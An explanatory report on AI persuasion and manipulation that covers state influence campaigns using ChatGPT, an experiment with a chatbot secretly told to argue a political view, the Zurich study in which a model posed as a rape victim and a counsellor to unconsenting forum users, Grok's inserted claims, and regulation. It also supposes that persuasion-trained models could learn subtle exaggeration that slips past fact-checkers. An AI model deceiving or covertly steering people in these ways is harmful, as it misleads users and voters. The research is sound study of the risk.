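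The two explanations lead to different predictions about exaggeration. If people weigh evidence well, exaggerating a fact should do little to persuade them, because they will discount a claim that goes beyond its support. If they can't check the claim, an exaggeration should work when it is stated as a fact. In that case, "Police data show that collisions on Mill Road regularly result in serious injury" should persuade people about as well as it would if it were true, and better than the accurate report of four collisions and no injuries. Calling the road a "death trap" should add much less, because it gives no new information.

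If the second explanation is right, exaggeration should also help a weak case more than a strong one, because a strong case already has enough true facts. The accuracy instruction produced a similar pattern, removing more than 60 per cent of GPT-4o's persuasive effect when the model argued for conspiracy theories and hardly any when it argued against them.

A model trained only to persuade might therefore learn to exaggerate in calm, specific sentences, and a fact-checker would catch only the ones that state something false.

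## Is there evidence of harm outside experiments?

People have used language models to try to deceive the public, and a few of these attempts reached news outlets and a politician. There is much less evidence that AI-written arguments have changed many people's opinions. In the best field experiment so far, eight weeks of hidden argument by a chatbot had about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation.

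### The campaigns OpenAI found

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two covert campaigns, one from Russia and one from Iran, whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned.

The Russian operators worked in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they ran a fake research organisation whose local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. Much of what it published was the employees' own research. The operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, but mostly to write reports for their superiors. Some of the campaign's false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

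In one of these reports, the operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet then reported that one such event had taken place, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on people who support Bandera.

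The Iranian operators invented seven journalists. They used ChatGPT to polish long articles, mostly about the war between the US and Iran, and to write pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies.

OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6, to rate how far such campaigns spread beyond the accounts that started them. The table combines ratings from Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024), OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

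| Reported | Campaign | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel | 2 or lower |
| August 2026 | Russian accounts promoting a fake institute | Low 3 |
| October 2026 | Iranian social media comments | 2 |
| October 2026 | Iranian articles | 4 |
| October 2026 | Russian campaign in Latin America | 5 |

A high rating doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. The Russian campaign seems to have been rated 5 largely because of one politician's reaction, and he may have held the same view of Bandera's supporters before he read the story. OpenAI also found that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

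AI's main contribution to the Iranian campaign was probably fluent English. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago such an operation would have struggled to write articles that legitimate outlets would publish. Among the 30 covert operations OpenAI has exposed, those that got material into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts.

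### Techniques in campaign text

No published study appears to have counted persuasion techniques in text from these campaigns. Such a count would be hard to interpret, as the Russian campaign that OpenAI reported in August 2026 illustrates. The campaign promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel. It used ChatGPT to write social media posts about the institute, as well as German posts that criticised Ukraine, the EU and the German government.

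OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from other people's work, some under the wrong author's name. The site also carried heated reports on Western countries. One described France as "opened like a safe" and sold off in parts, which a coder would mark as loaded language and probably as exaggeration. OpenAI's models didn't write that report, so a researcher who scored only the ChatGPT posts would miss some of the campaign's strongest language.

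The copied academic articles would probably score low on most techniques, but they helped deceive readers by making a fake institute look respectable. Similarly, an email asking a school to hold a history event may contain no exaggeration or appeal to fear. The Peruvian schools were misled about who sent the request, and a list of techniques has no label for a false sender.

Researchers could still code the Iranian articles alongside other articles about the war from the same outlets, to see whether the fake journalists exaggerated more than real ones. To find out whether ChatGPT added the exaggeration, they would also need the operators' drafts, which would have to come from OpenAI.

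### Eight weeks of hidden argument

The experiment in Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what would happen if a company quietly told its chatbot to push a political view. The researchers built their own chatbot service, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used the service for four weeks to get used to it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks:

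- **Hidden argument.** The chatbot argued against the participant's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It could raise the subject only when a conversation offered a natural opening, and at most once per conversation.
- **Open argument.** Participants used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. In the final survey, they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly challenged their view.
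- **Control.** Participants used the ordinary chatbot and had a final conversation about autumn.

| | Hidden argument | Open argument |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% interval for the change in support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The 0.034 figure combines three questions and is only just distinguishable from zero, while the 1-point change comes from a single question and can't be distinguished from zero.

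Participants in the hidden-argument group rarely saw the argument. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of participants had seen it mention the subject, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to every group's home page. By the end, the share had reached 60 per cent.

Rarity explains only part of the gap. Being in the hidden-argument group raised the chance of meeting the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only the people who met an argument, the effect on them was:

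0.034 / 0.51 = about 0.07 standard deviations

This effect is a fifth as large as that of the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings encountered more than twice as many arguments as people whose conversations offered the fewest openings, but they were no more persuaded.

The hidden arguments were also much shorter. The sentences that named basic income came to about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Timing may matter too, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while a hidden argument could be weeks old by the time of the survey. Among people whose conversations had given the model an opening to argue in the last 24 hours, the effect on those who encountered an argument was about 0.14. However, people who discuss the economy just before a survey may differ from those who don't.

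### Does it matter that the influence is hidden?

Because the two treatments differed in length, frequency and timing, the experiment can't show how much the secrecy itself weakened the argument. A smaller test within the same study suggests that secrecy wasn't the main obstacle, and that an undisclosed slant can work when the conversation is already about the subject. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed either to present it favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later.

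Users rarely start conversations about elections or voting. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when 0.51 per cent of US conversations with Claude concerned these topics and about 0.01 per cent asked for a voting recommendation. A hidden slant would therefore reach a small share of users, but at that rate 100 million conversations would still include about 10,000 requests for advice on how to vote.

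Participants could easily tell that the open conversation was meant to persuade them, and it persuaded them anyway. Some philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence, and by that definition the more manipulative treatment was less effective.

Even with the restrained hidden version, participants rated the service as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they sent about as many messages as the control group and trusted the service as much. Velez and colleagues argue that a company would have to raise politics more often or argue harder to get a larger effect, and that either change would be easier to notice. In May 2025, people noticed at once when xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

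A company that set out to persuade its users might still have a larger effect than this experiment did. It could train a model to persuade instead of relying on a system prompt, and its users wouldn't think they were in a study. But the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and chose a subject on which few Americans have firm views, so the effect could be smaller in a real election.

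The study contains one hint about one-sided writing, though it didn't measure exaggeration. The chatbot's passages in favour of basic income often left out drawbacks, while those against it often conceded some benefits first. The effect was 0.057 standard deviations among people who heard the case for basic income and 0.022 among those who heard the case against. One-sidedness could explain the larger effect, but the chatbot also raised the subject more often with the first group, and the researchers made this comparison only after the experiment.

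### Large effects in experiments, few signs in the world

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that experiments make persuasion unusually easy. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterm elections, and Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of this. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points.

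The election result is weak evidence about AI-written argument. An advertisement made with AI differs from a conversation, and many things can affect an election or make a poll wrong. A one-point effect would be undetectable given a four-point polling error.

Tadepalli's evidence from text-message canvassing is more direct. In one campaign, only 1.7 per cent of the targeted voters replied to the chatbot, and 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters, that would be 1,700 replies and between 170 and 340 long conversations, too few for even a very persuasive chatbot to change many votes.

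Tadepalli also calls foreign influence operations ineffective, based on OpenAI's ratings from May 2024. The ratings of 4 and 5 from October 2026 make that description out of date, at least in terms of reach. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026), OpenAI had never before reported a campaign it considered high-impact.

Simon thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. In an experiment, researchers pay people to read what the model writes. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, says it is unclear whether people would choose to have such long, fact-filled conversations outside a survey. OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps the operators of influence campaigns produce content but doesn't solve the problem of distributing it. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75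 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is useful but limited, because a campaign still has to pay to reach people.

Participants in most experiments hear one side and then give their opinion, whereas voters hear from rival campaigns, friends and the news for months. Both sides can also use the same models. If each side's arguments move people by similar amounts, overall opinion may barely change even though individual messages are persuasive. Most experimental effects also fade over several months, which is further evidence that the overall effect may be small.

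Large effects may have gone unmeasured because detection is poor. OpenAI can investigate accounts on its own service but not operators who run an open model on their own computers, and a covert campaign that succeeds is less likely to become known. Outsiders also can't see private conversations with chatbots. This explanation is hard to refute, which is a reason not to rely on it heavily. Independent auditors could test it by regularly asking each chatbot the same political questions.

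Experiments may also understate what models can do. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) compares two tests of GPT-4o based on ChangeMyView, a Reddit debating forum. In OpenAI's test, contractors rated the model's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human replies. Researchers in Zurich then secretly posted the model's replies on the forum, where the model reached about the 98th percentile for changing people's minds. The two tests used different measures, so the percentiles aren't directly comparable.

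The Zurich study is some of the clearest evidence of manipulation outside a laboratory. The model posed on a forum as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and the people it answered had not agreed to take part. But users of the forum ask strangers to challenge their views, so the model already had their attention. Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects elsewhere, and estimates that current AI's persuasive ability is somewhere between that of an average person and that of an average professional.

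Small effects can do harm if a chatbot has enough users. A shift of one percentage point could decide a close election, and a company could produce it by changing one of the chatbot's instructions. The basic income experiment was large, but not large enough to show whether a shift of that size would occur.

### How rules and company policies define the danger

Lawmakers and AI companies have to decide what counts as harmful manipulation before researchers determine how common it is. The table gives the date of each version described.

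| Rule or policy | What it treats as the danger | What a technique score could show |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 (2024) | Manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair a person's decision and cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to | That a system uses such techniques |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) | Strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or powerful decision-makers | That a model tends to manipulate, as one part of a risk assessment |
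| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | An ability to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm | How a model tries to influence people, in support of tests of its effects |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | No threshold for persuasion | Nothing that would trigger the framework |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2025) | No threshold for persuasion | Nothing that would trigger the policy |

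A technique score alone can't establish a breach of Article 5, a ban that has been in force since February 2025. Suppose a financial chatbot tells a customer to sell her savings by noon, citing a deadline it invented. A coder could identify the false urgency. A regulator would also have to show that it impaired her ability to make an informed decision, led her to a choice she would not otherwise have made, and caused her significant harm or was likely to. The regulator would not have to show that anyone intended the harm. A chatbot that called Mill Road a "death trap" to argue for a lower speed limit would probably be outside the ban, however much it exaggerated, because the lower limit is unlikely to cause significant harm.

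The Code of Practice is voluntary, and developers of the most capable models can use it to show that they comply with the Act. It is broader than Article 5 in one respect, since distorted beliefs can count as harmful manipulation even if no particular person makes a harmful decision. Signatories have to assess the risk of harmful manipulation in advance, and the Code's suggested evaluation methods range from benchmarks to studies with people. A high rate of manipulative cues would be relevant to this assessment, but a developer would still need evidence that the model could influence people on a large scale.

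Google DeepMind's threshold depends on a model's ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour, so the main evidence comes from experiments on people. In the company's own study, tripling the rate of manipulative cues made little difference to the results on public policy, which is a reason to rely on such experiments.

However, researchers can't ethically run experiments to measure some dangers, such as a model's ability to persuade people to join a terrorist group. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* therefore argues for measuring whether models attempt such persuasion, since an attempt that fails in a test could still create doubt or influence a more vulnerable person. A count of attempts is the most useful evidence in these cases, because even one attempt may be unacceptable.

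OpenAI once rated its models' persuasiveness from low to critical. When it dropped this rating in April 2025, it said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning, and investigations like those into the Russian and Iranian accounts. Wording can help start an investigation, as in the August 2026 case, which began with AI-generated social media posts. But the reasons for a ban are mostly who the operators are and what they are hiding.

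Anthropic likewise forbids influence operations in its usage policy. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, permits the model to appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. A technique score is closer to direct evidence of a violation under a rule like this, because a reply can break the rule whether or not it persuades anyone. The coder would still have to check the facts to judge whether an emotional appeal is accurate.
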